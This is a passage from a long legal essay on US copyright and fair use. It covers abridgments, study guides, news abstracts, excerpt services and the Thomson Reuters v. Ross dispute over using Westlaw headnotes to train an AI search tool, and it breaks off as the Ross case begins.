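Someone who wants to revive the old rule can argue that it survives as part of fair use. The Supreme Court said in 1985 that Congress had meant "to codify the common-law doctrine" of fair use, a passage Travis quotes in *Reliable Sources*. If the abridgment cases belonged to that doctrine, Congress codified them too. Judge Jon Newman gave this view some support in *Twin Peaks v. Publications International* (1993). He wrote that fair use was "closely connected to abridgments" in its origin and that early cases had suggested a real abridgment was always fair. But his court ruled against the publisher, whose book retold episodes of a television series in detail.

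The argument works only if the freedom to abridge was an early form of fair use. *Holcombe* is evidence that it was not, because McLean allowed an abridgment to damage sales in a way he would not have tolerated from a reviewer. Travis goes further and describes early fair use as a "virtual abandonment" of the older right to exercise learning and judgment on someone else's book. The argument also depends on the abridger's skill counting for as much as it did in 1741. That is unlikely after *Warhol*, where a shared purpose counted against fair use.

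The opposing argument is that Congress rejected fair abridgment, so the old cases show only what judges once thought relevant. This argument requires that "any other version" in the 1909 Act included abridgments, and section 6 makes little sense if it did not. But the 1976 Act shows that Congress did not mean to ban every unauthorised abridgment, since a court must still apply the four fair use factors to each one. Duke University Libraries points out that fair use now has to protect socially useful adaptations that were once outside copyright altogether, which is more than anyone designed it to do.

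The second argument describes the rule much better. Nobody can now defend a shortened book simply by showing that it is a genuine abridgment. But courts still consider how much someone took, why, and how it affected sales, as the judges did then, although they now give more weight to lost sales and less to the abridger's labour.

A lawyer can therefore cite these cases for their reasoning on particular points. All four came from circuit courts, so none binds a judge today, and *Folsom* owes its authority to the Supreme Court's later approval. An author can cite *Folsom* to show that even 5 percent of a work may be too much to copy if it is the best part. Either side can cite *Holcombe* for limiting an injunction to the infringing part of a book, but an AI developer who cited *Holcombe* as proof that summaries are lawful would be relying on a rule that Congress has replaced. *Stowe* is no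 longer a reliable guide to what counts as a copy.

Two less famous passages in *Folsom* bear more directly on AI. Story allowed that a writer might take a considerable part of an earlier work without piracy if it was fused into a new work until "undistinguishable in the mass" and the new work had other obvious purposes. A developer could fairly quote that passage in defense of training. But Story also quoted Lord Ellenborough's warning that literary property would collapse if an encyclopedia were allowed to "sweep up all modern works". Both judges were describing what a reader would find in a finished book, so neither passage settles what a developer may copy during training, when no reader sees the copies.

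## When does a study guide infringe?

Students usually buy a guide to a novel to learn what happens in it and what to say about it in an essay. Copyright law treats summary and analysis differently. When a guide writer explains why a character keeps lying to his wife, the explanation is the writer's own work, but recounting each lie passes on scenes that the novelist invented. Guide writers can't discuss a scene without describing some of it, so the hard question is how much of the story they may tell.

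Much of the answer comes from four rulings by federal courts in New York between 1993 and 2017. The accused publishers lost every case, for different reasons, and judges have since drawn on these rulings in disputes over AI-written summaries.

### Retelling with comment attached

The television series *Twin Peaks* premiered in April 1990, and that October Publications International published a 128-page guide to it. The guide had chapters on the actors, the creators, the music and the show's popularity, but 46 of its pages recounted the first eight episodes. The publisher admitted to using 89 lines of dialogue.

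In *Twin Peaks Productions, Inc. v. Publications International, Ltd.* (1993), the Second Circuit held that the 89 lines of dialogue were enough for substantial similarity. The judges also had "little doubt" that the long account of the episodes would have been enough by itself, because it gave every plot twist in the same order as the scripts. Rewording the dialogue would therefore not have prevented infringement. To show how detailed the account was, the judges quoted less than half of the summary of one episode. Those excerpts mention the victim's diary, the $10,000 in her safety deposit box and a necklace with half a golden heart on it.

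The judges were more sympathetic to the guide's fair use defense than the trial judge had been. They accepted that the guide was a work of comment and did not penalize it for being lowbrow. A comment on a soap opera in *Soap Opera Digest*, they wrote, was as eligible for fair use as one on *Masterpiece Theater* in the *New York Review of Books*. They also accepted that a critic could briefly describe a plot to comment on how the author built it, and that this would be transformative. But the publisher had gone far beyond that and simply told readers what happened. The judges treated the account as an abridgment, so the first fair use factor went against the publisher.

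The second and third factors also favoured the owner, since the scripts were fiction and the publisher had taken a lot from them. The judges called market harm "a fairly close question" but decided that it favoured the owner at least slightly. They thought someone who had missed an episode might read the guide instead of renting the videotape, and the owner had already licensed two *Twin Peaks* books, including a diary of the murdered girl. The publisher had to pay $120,000, or $15,000 for each episode.

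The judges contrasted the guide with *Opera Stories*, a book that a New York court had declined to stop in 1911. The book's short summaries gave only a "vague, fragmentary and superficial idea" of the plaintiff's two operas. Evidently, a summary can be too short and vague to infringe, in which case its writer needs no defence.

The *Twin Peaks* guide contained a good deal of commentary. Fredrik Colting and Melissa Medina's KinderGuides, a series of illustrated books for small children, contained much less. In 2016 they published the first four of a planned fifty, based on Jack Kerouac's *On the Road*, Truman Capote's *Breakfast at Tiffany's*, Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Each book had a few dozen pages of story, followed by two pages each of main characters, key words, quiz questions and analysis.

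In *Penguin Random House LLC v. Colting* (2017), Judge Jed Rakoff of the Southern District of New York ruled for the novels' owners on infringement and fair use without a trial. He considered three changes that Colting and Medina said were transformative. They had shortened the novels, but that only made the books abridgments. They had removed the adult themes, which Rakoff compared with an airline cutting an R-rated film to show it to children on a flight. The airline still has to pay for the film. They had also added the pages at the back, and their own lawyer told the court that this was to make the books fair use. Rakoff rejected this, writing that fair use is "not a jacket to be worn over an otherwise infringing outfit".

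Colting and Medina also wanted Rakoff to judge the amount taken by percentages. He asked instead whether they had needed to copy so much to comment on the novels. They obviously had not, since nearly all of each guide retold the novel's story. A critic who writes forty pages of argument about *On the Road* can describe many of the same scenes and have a much better case for fair use, because each description helps the reader follow the argument.

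### Facts about people who don't exist

Copyright does not cover facts, so anyone may report that Hemingway wrote *The Old Man and the Sea*. Colting and Medina argued that they were equally free to report that its hero, Santiago, goes 84 days without catching a fish, because this was a "fictional fact". Rakoff called the argument "sophistry". Hemingway made up the 84 days, so they are part of his expression.

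Colting and Medina also argued that the novels had stock characters and standard plots. They described *Breakfast at Tiffany's* as a story about a small-town girl in the big city, and *The Old Man and the Sea* as a story of man against nature. Rakoff wrote that, on this theory, *Don Quixote* would be just a hackneyed version of the *Odyssey*. He agreed that anyone can use a general type or plot, but the KinderGuide was about Holly Golightly in particular. It kept the novel's wording on her business card and its name for her spells of fear, "the mean reds".

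Rakoff took the rule on invented facts from a case about a quiz book, *The Seinfeld Aptitude Test* by Beth Golub. Its 132 pages contained 643 questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld*, such as which profession George claims in order to impress a woman (marine biologist). Golub had taken notes while watching the show and drew on 84 of the 86 episodes broadcast by then. Every right answer came from a script, though she wrote the wrong answers herself.

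The Second Circuit's *Castle Rock Entertainment, Inc. v. Carol Publishing Group, Inc.* (1998) goes further than *Twin Peaks* on similarity. The judges accepted that nobody could work out the plot of a single episode from Golub's questions, or even picture the four main characters. They held that this did not matter, because the test was whether she had taken enough protected expression.

The judges also treated the whole series as one work and added up all 643 fragments, which weakened Golub's case. The episode she used most supplied twenty questions, which quoted between 3.6 and 5.6 percent of it. The judges said that Golub would have had a stronger case if she had asked a few questions about each of 84 unrelated programmes. The publisher of a guide to a series of novels therefore can't rely on having taken only a little from each volume.

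The defence lawyers argued that the quiz was fair use because it criticised *Seinfeld* by exposing its "nothingness". The front cover did call *Seinfeld* a show about "absolutely nothing", though as a compliment. The judges concluded from the back cover, which invited fans to satisfy their "between-episode cravings", that the book existed to entertain people who already liked the show. They added that Golub would have had a better defence if the wrong answers she wrote had made fun of *Seinfeld*.

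The Second Circuit also corrected a mistake it had made in *Twin Peaks*, where it reasoned that copying enough to infringe could by itself decide the third factor, the amount taken, for the owner. A defendant needs fair use only after copying that much, so every defendant would lose the factor on that reasoning. Following *Campbell*, the court asked instead whether the amount suited the purpose. Golub still lost, because making the point that a comedy is about nothing did not require 643 questions.

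### An encyclopedia of Harry Potter

Steven Vander Ark ran a free website called *The Harry Potter Lexicon*. J.K. Rowling said publicly that she had used it to check facts while writing the Harry Potter novels. In 2007 RDR Books prepared to publish part of it as a printed encyclopedia, and Rowling sued together with Warner Bros., which made the films.

Judge Robert Patterson of the Southern District of New York decided *Warner Bros. Entertainment Inc. v. RDR Books* (2008) after hearing the evidence at a trial that year. His ruling is the most useful of the four for anyone who writes guides, because he approved of the kind of book Vander Ark was writing and then explained what was wrong with this particular book.

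The manuscript had 2,437 alphabetical entries on everything from major characters to minor spells. Patterson readily found substantial similarity, since Vander Ark had taken thousands of invented facts and a good deal of Rowling's wording. But he held that the book was not a derivative work. An entry on one spell might combine details from several novels, and a reader who went from A to Z would not get the story in anything like Rowling's order. A few entries came closer to a retelling. The eleven-page entry on Harry Potter covered the main events of all seven novels, though in much less detail than the *Twin Peaks* summaries.

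Patterson also found that the encyclopedia had a new purpose, since people read the novels for pleasure but would use the encyclopedia to look things up. Rowling's side objected that Vander Ark had added hardly any analysis and that some of his word origins were wrong. Patterson thought these objections were irrelevant, because a reference book can be useful without criticism. He had good evidence that this one was useful, including a film producer's remark that Warner Bros. used the website almost every day.

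Vander Ark lost largely because of how he wrote the entries. Rowling describes "Clankers", which are small metal instruments, as making a noise "like miniature hammers on anvils". Vander Ark wrote "like tiny hammers on anvil". Patterson pointed out that someone can explain what a Clanker is without borrowing the simile. He had no complaint about a sentence in the entry on boggarts, creatures that take the shape of whatever a person fears most. That sentence reduced a seven-page lesson on fighting them to a plain statement that a teacher had taught it. Vander Ark also left out references where readers would have needed them. His five-page entry on the headmaster, Albus Dumbledore, had no citations, which made it harder to defend as a finding aid.

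Vander Ark had a bigger problem with two short books that Rowling had written to accompany the novels, an A-to-Z of magical beasts and an account of a sport played on broomsticks. He said that parts of them "were essentially encyclopedias already". He had copied most of their content, so his purpose differed only slightly from Rowling's, and a buyer of his book would have had little reason to buy the two companion books. This harm and the copied wording led the Southern District of New York to reject fair use. The court permanently barred publication and awarded $6,750.

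If Vander Ark had described things in his own words, cited his sources consistently and taken much less from the two short books, he would have met most of Patterson's objections. Such an encyclopedia would probably have had a good fair use defence in 2008. That defence is less certain after *Warhol*, but looking something up is further from the original's purpose than reading the same story in a shorter form.

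### Which markets belong to the author?

Under the fourth factor, courts count only the harm that arises because people use the copy in place of the original or another version that the author might license. A harsh review can ruin a novel's sales without causing this kind of harm. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court limited those other versions to the kinds that authors "would in general develop or license others to develop". Novelists sell film rights, for example, but they rarely license criticism of their own books.

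The finding of market harm did not depend on actual lost sales. *Seinfeld*'s audience grew after the quiz book came out. The show's executive producer called it "a fun little book", and the network that broadcast the show had asked for free copies and given them away with its promotions. The Second Circuit still counted market harm against Golub, because quiz books were the sort of thing the show's owner might produce. The owner had shown very little interest in producing them, but the judges said it was entitled not to.

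Rakoff applied the same rule to the KinderGuides. Hemingway's estate had turned down proposals for a children's version of *The Old Man and the Sea*, and nobody had authorised children's versions of the other three novels. Colting and Medina said that the owners merely wanted to prevent new books. Rakoff answered that Congress had not created a "use-it-or-lose-it mechanism" for copyright. The law protects an author's choice not to have a children's version.

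But authors can't claim every market their work creates. Rowling had talked since 1998 about writing her own Harry Potter encyclopedia and had begun collecting material for it. Patterson held that Vander Ark was free to compete with it, because reference guides were not derivative works and she had no exclusive right to that market. The Second Circuit had likewise said, in a footnote to the *Seinfeld* ruling, that an owner who starts licensing parodies or news reports does not gain the right to stop other people's.

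These rulings are consistent, but they make the fourth factor depend heavily on the first. A judge who sees a quiz book as more entertainment for fans will treat its market as the owner's, while a judge who sees it as a reference work will treat that market as open to everyone. The fourth factor carries independent weight only when there is evidence of what owners actually sell. That evidence was strong in *Colting*, where both sides agreed that publishers often license children's editions of adult novels. It was weak in *Castle Rock*, where the owner had licensed one companion book and a CD-ROM that might one day include some trivia.

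In *Dodsley v. Kinnersley* (1761), the judge let a magazine print its abridgment of *Rasselas* partly because the book's owners had already published one. An American judge today would count the owners' abridgment against the magazine, as evidence that the magazine was competing in the owners' market.

### Ordinary study guides

None of the four books was an ordinary study guide. TheWrap's *Sorry Kids* reports that the KinderGuides' publishers likened their books to Cliffs Notes, a well-known American series of study guides, and promised to appeal. But Rakoff did not rule on Cliffs Notes. The *Twin Peaks* opinion also cites an earlier dispute involving the series, but that was a trademark dispute over the use of its title.

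A study guide to a novel is probably safest if it is arranged by theme or character, tells only as much of the plot as each point needs, and quotes short passages in order to discuss them. It is much riskier to go through the novel scene by scene, repeat the best lines and put the analysis in a separate section at the end. Many guides combine the two by summarizing each chapter and then discussing it, and the summaries are the part most open to attack. The *Twin Peaks* publisher lost mainly because of one chapter of plot summaries in a seven-chapter book.

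Doing well on one of these points does not make up for doing badly on another. Golub quoted little and did not retell the story in order, but she offered no commentary. Vander Ark had a good purpose and a new arrangement but copied too much of Rowling's language. The copyright owner's other products matter too. The owners of *2001* had authorised a simplified edition with exercises for people learning English, so a guide that did the same job would compete with it directly. A guide to a history book or a science textbook can take more from its source, because the facts in those books are real.

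Few ordinary study guides have led to a court ruling, but that does not show they are lawful. Guides to Shakespeare or Jane Austen are not evidence either way, since those works are out of copyright. Living authors may tolerate guides because schools that use them also buy the novels, or because a lawsuit would cost more than they could recover. They can also change their minds. Rowling praised Vander Ark's website three years before she sued over the book, and the network's friendliness towards the *Seinfeld* quiz did not help Golub in court.

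In Britain, authors did sue over study notes. In *Sillitoe v McGraw-Hill Book Co* (1983), the plaintiffs claimed that Coles Notes, which the defendants had imported and distributed, infringed the copyright in the works the notes discussed. The court allowed the importers fourteen days after the plaintiffs' warning letters to consider their position, and treated them as knowing about the problem after that. By carrying on, it said, they chose "to take the risk of finding their legal advice wrong". The court also considered whether quoting without naming the source made a use unfair. British publishers have to rely on the narrower defence of fair dealing.

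American courts also consider warnings, but only for some purposes. In *Castle Rock*, the court said that continuing to sell a book after a complaint has no bearing on whether the use is fair, since nobody needs permission for a fair use. But in *Twin Peaks*, the publisher kept selling after a specific warning, and the Second Circuit upheld a finding that it had infringed wilfully. The publisher's lawyer testified that he had read the manuscript and thought it was fair use, but he had never put that opinion in writing. The finding of wilfulness raised the maximum damages the owner could claim for each episode from $20,000 to $100,000.

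## How far may news and other facts be summarised?

Copyright does not protect facts, so anyone who reads in a newspaper that a steel company has raised its prices may repeat the news, even for money. The newspaper's copyright covers the reporter's choice and order of facts and the words that describe them.

Lawyers call this protection thin. Judges leave out the facts when they compare a news story with a summary of it, and they usually want to see more copying than they would for a novel before they find infringement. Several companies that sold short versions of other people's news and research still lost in court, because they took wording or footage along with the facts.

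Copyright doesn't directly reward the cost of gathering news either. In 1918 the Supreme Court recognised a separate "quasi property" right that a news agency could enforce against a rival in the same business, according to the summary in Open Casebook's *23 Misappropriation*. Publishers still bring these "hot news" claims, but federal copyright law now overrides many of them.

### Comline's 22 abstracts

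The clearest ruling on news summaries is the Second Circuit's in *Nihon Keizai Shimbun, Inc. v. Comline Business Data, Inc.* (1999). The plaintiff, known as Nikkei, publishes Japanese business newspapers and sells some of their articles in English. Comline sold English "abstracts" of Japanese business news. Its staff chose articles, translated them and rewrote them in a consistent style, taking about 36 minutes per article. Comline published about 17,000 abstracts in 1997, roughly a third of them from Nikkei's publications.

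Nikkei sued Comline over its abstracts of 22 Nikkei articles. After a two-day trial, Judge Denise Cote awarded Nikkei $10,000 for each article. Comline appealed, arguing that it had copied only facts. The appeal judges made their own comparison of the articles and abstracts, and decided that 20 of the abstracts infringed and two did not.

The 20 infringing abstracts followed Nikkei's articles sentence by sentence, in the original order. Comline occasionally joined two sentences, split one or moved a fact from one to another. On average, each abstract used about two-thirds of the protected material in its article. The judges described the abstracts as "direct, if not word-for-word, translations".

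One of the other two, Exhibit 12E, used nearly all the facts in Nikkei's article but put them in a different order and in new sentences. The judges held that it took no protected expression. Exhibit 21E was as close to the original as the infringing abstracts, but it covered only the first paragraph of a six-paragraph article, or about 20 percent of the material. The judges held that it did not infringe because it took so little, though they said it was "a close call at that".

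They also said they were not setting 20 percent as a safe limit. A professional abstract writer would therefore do much better to imitate Exhibit 12E. A complete summary of the facts can be lawful, while a less complete one can infringe if it follows the original's sentences.

Comline pleaded fair use as a news reporter for the 20 infringing abstracts. The judges found the abstracts "not in the least 'transformative'" and agreed with Cote that they competed with Nikkei's articles. But they said she was wrong to count Comline's copying of the "crucial facts" against it, because crucial facts get no more protection than minor ones. A publisher can therefore lose readers to a summary and have no claim. An abstract that gave every important fact in different words might compete with Nikkei's articles just as well as the 20 did, but a court considers lost sales only after finding that someone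 copied expression.

Comline also argued that 20 articles hardly mattered because Nikkei publishes 90,000 a year. The judges answered that each article has its own copyright. In the *Seinfeld* case, the same court had treated the whole series as one work. Both approaches helped the copyright owner. Under the one in *Nihon*, a newspaper publisher need not show that anyone took a large share of its output.

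Comline did win the right to name Nikkei as its source without infringing Nikkei's trademark. The judges also reworded the order against Comline so that it covered only abstracts similar to the "copyrighted elements" of an article. Comline could therefore keep summarising Nikkei's news as it had in Exhibit 12E.

### Analysis and forecasts

Nikkei's articles mostly reported events. In *Wainwright Securities Inc. v. Wall Street Transcript Corporation* (1977), a case Cote had relied on, the research reports were valuable mainly for the author's opinion of events. H. C. Wainwright & Co., a brokerage, published research on about 275 companies for more than 900 clients. A report could run to 40 pages and take an analyst several months. The *Wall Street Transcript*, a weekly newspaper, printed abstracts of these reports and promised its readers "a fast-reading, pinpointed account" of them.

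The opinion prints part of one abstract beside its source, a report on the company FMC. The newspaper had copied whole phrases almost unchanged, including the remark that FMC was "far enough along on the learning curve" to avoid large cost overruns on its tankers. Judge Mishler, writing for the Second Circuit, held that copyright protects an author's "analysis or interpretation of events" along with the structure, wording and emphasis. The court upheld a preliminary injunction against the abstracts, for which Wainwright had to show only that it would probably win.

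The word "analysis" can easily be read too broadly. An analyst's conclusion that a company's profits will rise is an idea, and it is a fact that she reached it. Mishler's own comparison supports a narrower reading. He contrasted the *Transcript*'s conduct with that of *The Wall Street Journal*, which had reported Wainwright's views on the steel industry, including profit estimates for six companies. The *Journal*'s articles had appeared a year apart, and it had not advertised itself as a cheap way to get the same research.

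These differences help to show which newspaper was making a fair use, but not which paragraphs contained protected expression. The *Journal* had quoted several of the analyst's sentences too. The comparison in *Nihon* is a better way to identify protected expression. Mishler also stressed the time, money and labour that went into the reports. That matters less now, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, that effort alone does not earn a copyright.

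Small specialist publishers still have one advantage. The House committee on the 1976 Act wrote, in a passage Mishler quotes, that fair use should be "considerably narrower" for newsletters than for mass-circulation magazines. When a newsletter has only a few hundred subscribers, a competitor can do serious damage by copying a small part of it.

### Three hundred words of a president's memoirs

In *Harper & Row, Publishers, Inc. v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court held that quoting a few hundred words from former President Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs was not fair use. *Time* magazine had agreed to pay $25,000 to print a 7,500-word excerpt, about Ford's pardon of Richard Nixon, shortly before the book came out. Two or three weeks before *Time*'s article was due, someone secretly brought the manuscript to Victor Navasky, the editor of *The Nation*. He quickly wrote a 2,250-word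 article made up entirely of quotations, paraphrases and facts from the manuscript. *Time* cancelled its own article and refused to pay the $12,500 it still owed.

The lower courts disagreed about how much of this material Ford's publishers could own. The trial judge held that copyright protected the facts and Ford's reflections together, as a "totality". The appeals court excluded the facts, the public documents and other people's remarks, which left about 300 words, and held that quoting those words was fair use.

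The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. It accepted that *The Nation* had every right to publish the information first, but held that it could not use so many of Ford's own words. The quotations were a tiny part of the manuscript, but the Court treated them as "essentially the heart of the book", and they played a key role in Navasky's article.

This rule has often helped publishers since, but the facts of the case were unusual. Ford's manuscript was unpublished, which the Court considered very important, while most news summaries are based on published articles. *Time*'s cancellation was also direct proof of harm. The "heart" also has to be in the author's expression. If the most newsworthy fact in a book counted as its heart, *The Nation* could not have reported that fact at all.

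### Excerpts and clips

An excerpt reproduces the author's own words, so its publisher can't use the defence that succeeded for Exhibit 12E. The publisher has to argue that it took very little or that the use was fair.

Meltwater, a media monitoring company, charged businesses and government agencies thousands of dollars a year for excerpts from online news. Its software scanned about 162,000 news sites a day for each customer's keywords. For each match, the customer usually received the headline, a link, up to 300 characters from the opening of the article, and about 140 characters around the keyword. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that newspapers own jointly, sued Meltwater over excerpts from 33 AP articles.

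In *The Associated Press v. Meltwater U.S. Holdings, Inc.* (2013), Judge Cote, who had also tried Nikkei's suit, found that Meltwater had taken between 4.5 and 61 percent of each article. The share depended partly on the length of the article. The articles averaged 504 words, but the shortest, about modern pentathlon's new "no needles" rule against doping, had only 75. Meltwater's excerpt contained its whole first sentence and most of its second. A company that limits its excerpts to a fixed number of characters can therefore copy most of a short article.

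Meltwater didn't deny that it had copied protected expression. It argued that it was a search engine whose excerpts helped readers find the original articles. But its subscribers followed the links to those articles only 0.08 percent of the time, and one employee recommended telling customers that an excerpt "saves you time so you don't have to read the full article". Google's news alerts were on average about half as long as Meltwater's excerpts. Meltwater sent its Canadian customers only headlines, which made it hard to argue that the service needed longer excerpts.

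AP also licensed excerpts to Meltwater's competitors. One licence allowed the headline and the first 140 characters. By refusing to pay, Meltwater deprived AP of a fee in an established market and undercut the companies that did pay. Cote rejected Meltwater's fair use defence without a trial. She also rejected the argument that website owners had consented to the copying by not using robots.txt, a file used to ask automated programs to stay away. In her view, Meltwater was trying to make copyright owners responsible for preventing unauthorised copying.

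Part of Cote's reasoning is open to challenge. Meltwater always took the lede, the opening of a news story, and she gave weight to AP's evidence that a lede conveys "the heart of the story" and takes skill to write. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had supported Meltwater in court, objected that copyright doesn't give something extra protection because it is difficult (reprinted in Boing Boing, 2013).

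McSherry had a good point. A lede matters largely because it contains the most important facts, and those get no special protection under *Nihon*. In the pentathlon lede, the facts are which sport adopted which rule and when, and there aren't many ways to write that sentence. But Meltwater had conceded infringement, so Cote never had to decide how much of each lede was protected. Another defendant could contest that, but it would still have trouble with fair use if, like Meltwater, it sold excerpts in competition with companies that paid for them.

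TVEyes offered a similar service for broadcasting. It recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock. For about $500 a month, clients could search the recordings for a term and watch clips of up to ten minutes in which someone had said it. In *Fox News Network, LLC v. TVEyes, Inc.* (2018), Fox objected on appeal only to the clips, and the Second Circuit held that they were not fair use.

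The judges compared the clips with Google Books, which they had approved three years earlier. Google let users search millions of books but showed them only three-line "snippets", at most three per book for any search term. It showed none from dictionaries or cookbooks, where three lines might be all a reader wanted. Ten minutes of television news would probably include everything a channel had said on a subject. TVEyes argued that Fox's programmes were factual, but the judges replied that this didn't let anyone copy news reports freely. A client could have noted down the facts and passed them on, but TVEyes was supplying the broadcast itself.

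The judges also counted the licence fees that TVEyes had not paid. A defendant may object that this reasoning is circular, since an owner can demand a fee only if the use infringes. The judges accepted this point, but they thought TVEyes's own success proved that clients would pay well for searchable clips.

The majority called the clips "somewhat transformative" because they helped clients find relevant material in a vast amount of programming. Judge Kaplan agreed with the result but doubted that the clips were transformative. *Warhol* has since strengthened his position, because the *TVEyes* majority found that TVEyes's clients watched the news for the same purpose as Fox's ordinary viewers. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2018, according to Copyright Alliance's *Fox News Network v. TVEyes*.

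### Indexes

Fox did not challenge the search function, so the Second Circuit expressed no view on it. A search tool that only tells people where to look is a kind of index, and a federal court in New Jersey had considered a printed index in *New York Times Co. v. Roxbury Data Interface, Inc.* (1977).

*The New York Times* publishes an annual index to its articles. Roxbury was preparing a 22-volume list of every personal name in those indexes from 1851 to 1974, more than three million names. Each entry cited a page of the Times Index, not the newspaper. Someone researching a person with a forty-year career could go straight to the right volumes of the Times Index, but still needed those volumes to find the articles.

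Judge Meanor refused to block the list while the case went on. Roxbury had copied about half the headings in the Times Index, or 8 percent of its words, and had added almost no information. But it had not copied the references to the newspaper's pages, which Meanor regarded as the substance of the Times's copyright. If it had, he wrote, it would have produced "an abridgement or other version" of the Times Index. He expected little harm to sales, because the list was useless to a library without the Times Index. The ruling was preliminary and applied the law as it stood before the 1976 Act took effect, so it is weaker authority than *Nihon*.

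An index directs readers to the original, while an abstract restates the original's content and may leave them no reason to read it. Excerpts can have either effect. Google's snippets were too short to replace a book, but most of Meltwater's customers apparently read the excerpt without opening the full article.

### A worked comparison

Suppose that a local newspaper publishes this invented story:

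> Just before dawn on Tuesday, the old swing bridge at Port Harlow groaned, shuddered and stuck fast, halfway between open and shut. By breakfast, eleven fishing boats sat trapped upriver and the town's only ambulance was on the wrong bank. Engineers blamed a cracked gear, which inspectors had flagged in March. The council, which twice postponed the $240,000 repair to pay for a parking lot, now faces awkward questions. Engineers hope to reopen the bridge by Friday.

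A news service writes summary A:

> Port Harlow's swing bridge may be out of use until Friday because of a cracked gear. Inspectors reported the fault in March, but the council twice delayed the $240,000 repair and spent the money on parking. Since the bridge jammed early on Tuesday, eleven fishing boats have been unable to get downriver, and the town's one ambulance cannot cross.

A competing service writes summary B:

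> Before dawn on Tuesday, Port Harlow's old swing bridge creaked, shook and jammed half open. By breakfast, eleven fishing boats were stuck upriver and the only ambulance was on the wrong side. Engineers blamed a cracked gear that inspectors had noted in March. The council, which twice delayed the repair to fund a parking lot, faces awkward questions.

The original has 77 words, summary A has 59 and summary B has 62, so length won't distinguish the two summaries. A judge following *Nihon* would first set aside the facts: the jammed bridge, the boats, the ambulance, the gear, the delays, the cost and the dates. The original's expression is mainly its three verbs for the bridge, its description of the town at breakfast, its "awkward questions" and the order in which it tells the story.

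Summary A has almost none of this. It opens with the closure, moves back to the inspection and the council's decisions, and describes the boats and the ambulance last. It shares phrases such as "cracked gear" and "fishing boats", but there are few other sensible ways to name those things. Like Exhibit 12E, it repeats nearly all the facts but probably does not infringe.

Summary B leaves out the cost and the reopening date, so it reports fewer facts than summary A. But it follows four of the original's five sentences in order, replaces each of the three verbs with a synonym and keeps the phrase "awkward questions". It resembles the 20 abstracts that infringed. Fair use would probably not protect it, since it adds no comment and serves readers who want the same news.

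A third service might copy only the opening sentence, word for word. That sentence contains 22 of the 77 words, or about 29 percent, which is more than the share copied in Exhibit 21E, which the judges found a close case. It is also the most vividly written sentence in the story. A court could decide either for or against infringement. The service's fair use defence would depend heavily on whether its readers went on to the newspaper's site and whether the newspaper already sold licences for excerpts.

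## May a digest of the law be used to train its rival?

Anyone may copy the judges' sentences in a court opinion, unlike those in a news story, where only the facts are free to repeat and the newspaper owns the wording. Legal publishers can own only what they add to the opinions, such as headnotes and indexes, and they have sued each other over those additions since the nineteenth century. In the latest of these suits, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the Third Circuit ruled that copying headnotes to train a search tool was not fair use. It was the first US appeals court to decide a case on AI training.

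### Who owns the law reports?

The Supreme Court held in *Wheaton v. Peters* (1834) that no publisher of its opinions could own them. Two 1888 cases settled what this meant for headnotes. In *Banks v. Manchester*, a publisher with an exclusive contract to print the decisions of Ohio's highest court sued a man who had printed some of them in a legal magazine. Ohio's judges wrote their own headnotes. The Court held that copyright did not cover anything judges wrote as part of their job, including headnotes, because the law binds every citizen and so is "free for publication to all".

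A month later, in *Callaghan v. Myers*, the Court upheld the copyright in several volumes of Illinois reports. The reporter, Norman Freeman, had written the headnotes, statements of facts and indexes himself, and a rival publisher had infringed by using them. Illinois's headnotes were protected while Ohio's were not because different people had written them. In 2020 the Court made a similar distinction when it held that nobody could own the official annotations to Georgia's statutes, because their author was a body acting for the state legislature.

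Westlaw's headnotes are on the Illinois side of this line because a private company's editors write them. The American National Standards Institute (2025) and other groups made that point in a brief supporting Thomson Reuters and argued that Ross had misapplied *Banks*.

*West Publishing Co. v. Lawyers' Co-operative Publishing Co.* (1897) was closer to the dispute over Ross. West, now part of Thomson Reuters, sued a competitor whose editors had used West's copyrighted case summaries to prepare their own digest. The Second Circuit sided with West. The editors could have read the opinions, which nobody owned, and written their own summaries. Unlike Ross, which never sold anything that contained a headnote, the competitor produced a printed digest that a judge could compare with West's.

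### How a headnote became training data

Westlaw displays headnotes above the opinion, and clicking on one takes the reader to the passage it summarises. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves described the editors' instructions in the Third Circuit's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026). Editors should keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible and generally follow the court's language. But a headnote has to make sense to someone who hasn't read the opinion, so editors often have to reword.

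Three computer science students at the University of Toronto had the idea for Ross during an IBM competition. They wanted to let lawyers ask legal questions in ordinary English instead of typing keywords. Ross had about ten million court opinions that anyone could copy, but its software still had to learn which passages answered which questions. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, Thomson Reuters argued that it had refused Ross a licence and that Ross then got the content through another company, LegalEase Solutions.

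LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the writer labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes because these were "an easy way" to frame questions.

For example, suppose a judge had written this (the example is invented):

> Mrs Doyle took the June rent with the dog asleep at her feet, so she cannot insist in July that the tenant either remove the dog or leave.

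The headnote might read:

> A landlord who accepts rent knowing that the tenant has broken a term of the lease gives up the right to evict the tenant for that breach.

A memo writer in a hurry could turn it into a question by adding one word and changing another:

> Does a landlord who accepts rent knowing that the tenant has broken a term of the lease give up the right to evict the tenant for that breach?

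The passage about the dog would probably be the "great" answer, because the writers most often used the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The writer would then look for weaker matches and an irrelevant passage, perhaps one about dog bites. Ross converted the memos into a machine-readable format and used them to train its software to recognize responsive passages. Ross therefore benefited from the Westlaw editors' decisions about how to state the point of law and which passage to attach it to.

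Ross's customers did not see the memos or the headnotes. *Headnote Wars in the AI Space* (Crouch, 2025) describes Ross's product as a search engine that took a question in plain English and returned ranked passages from opinions, with citations, without generating any text of its own.

### Why 2,243 headnotes?

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and Ross closed the next year, blaming the cost of the suit. Judge Stephanos Bibas of the Third Circuit heard the case as a trial judge in Delaware.

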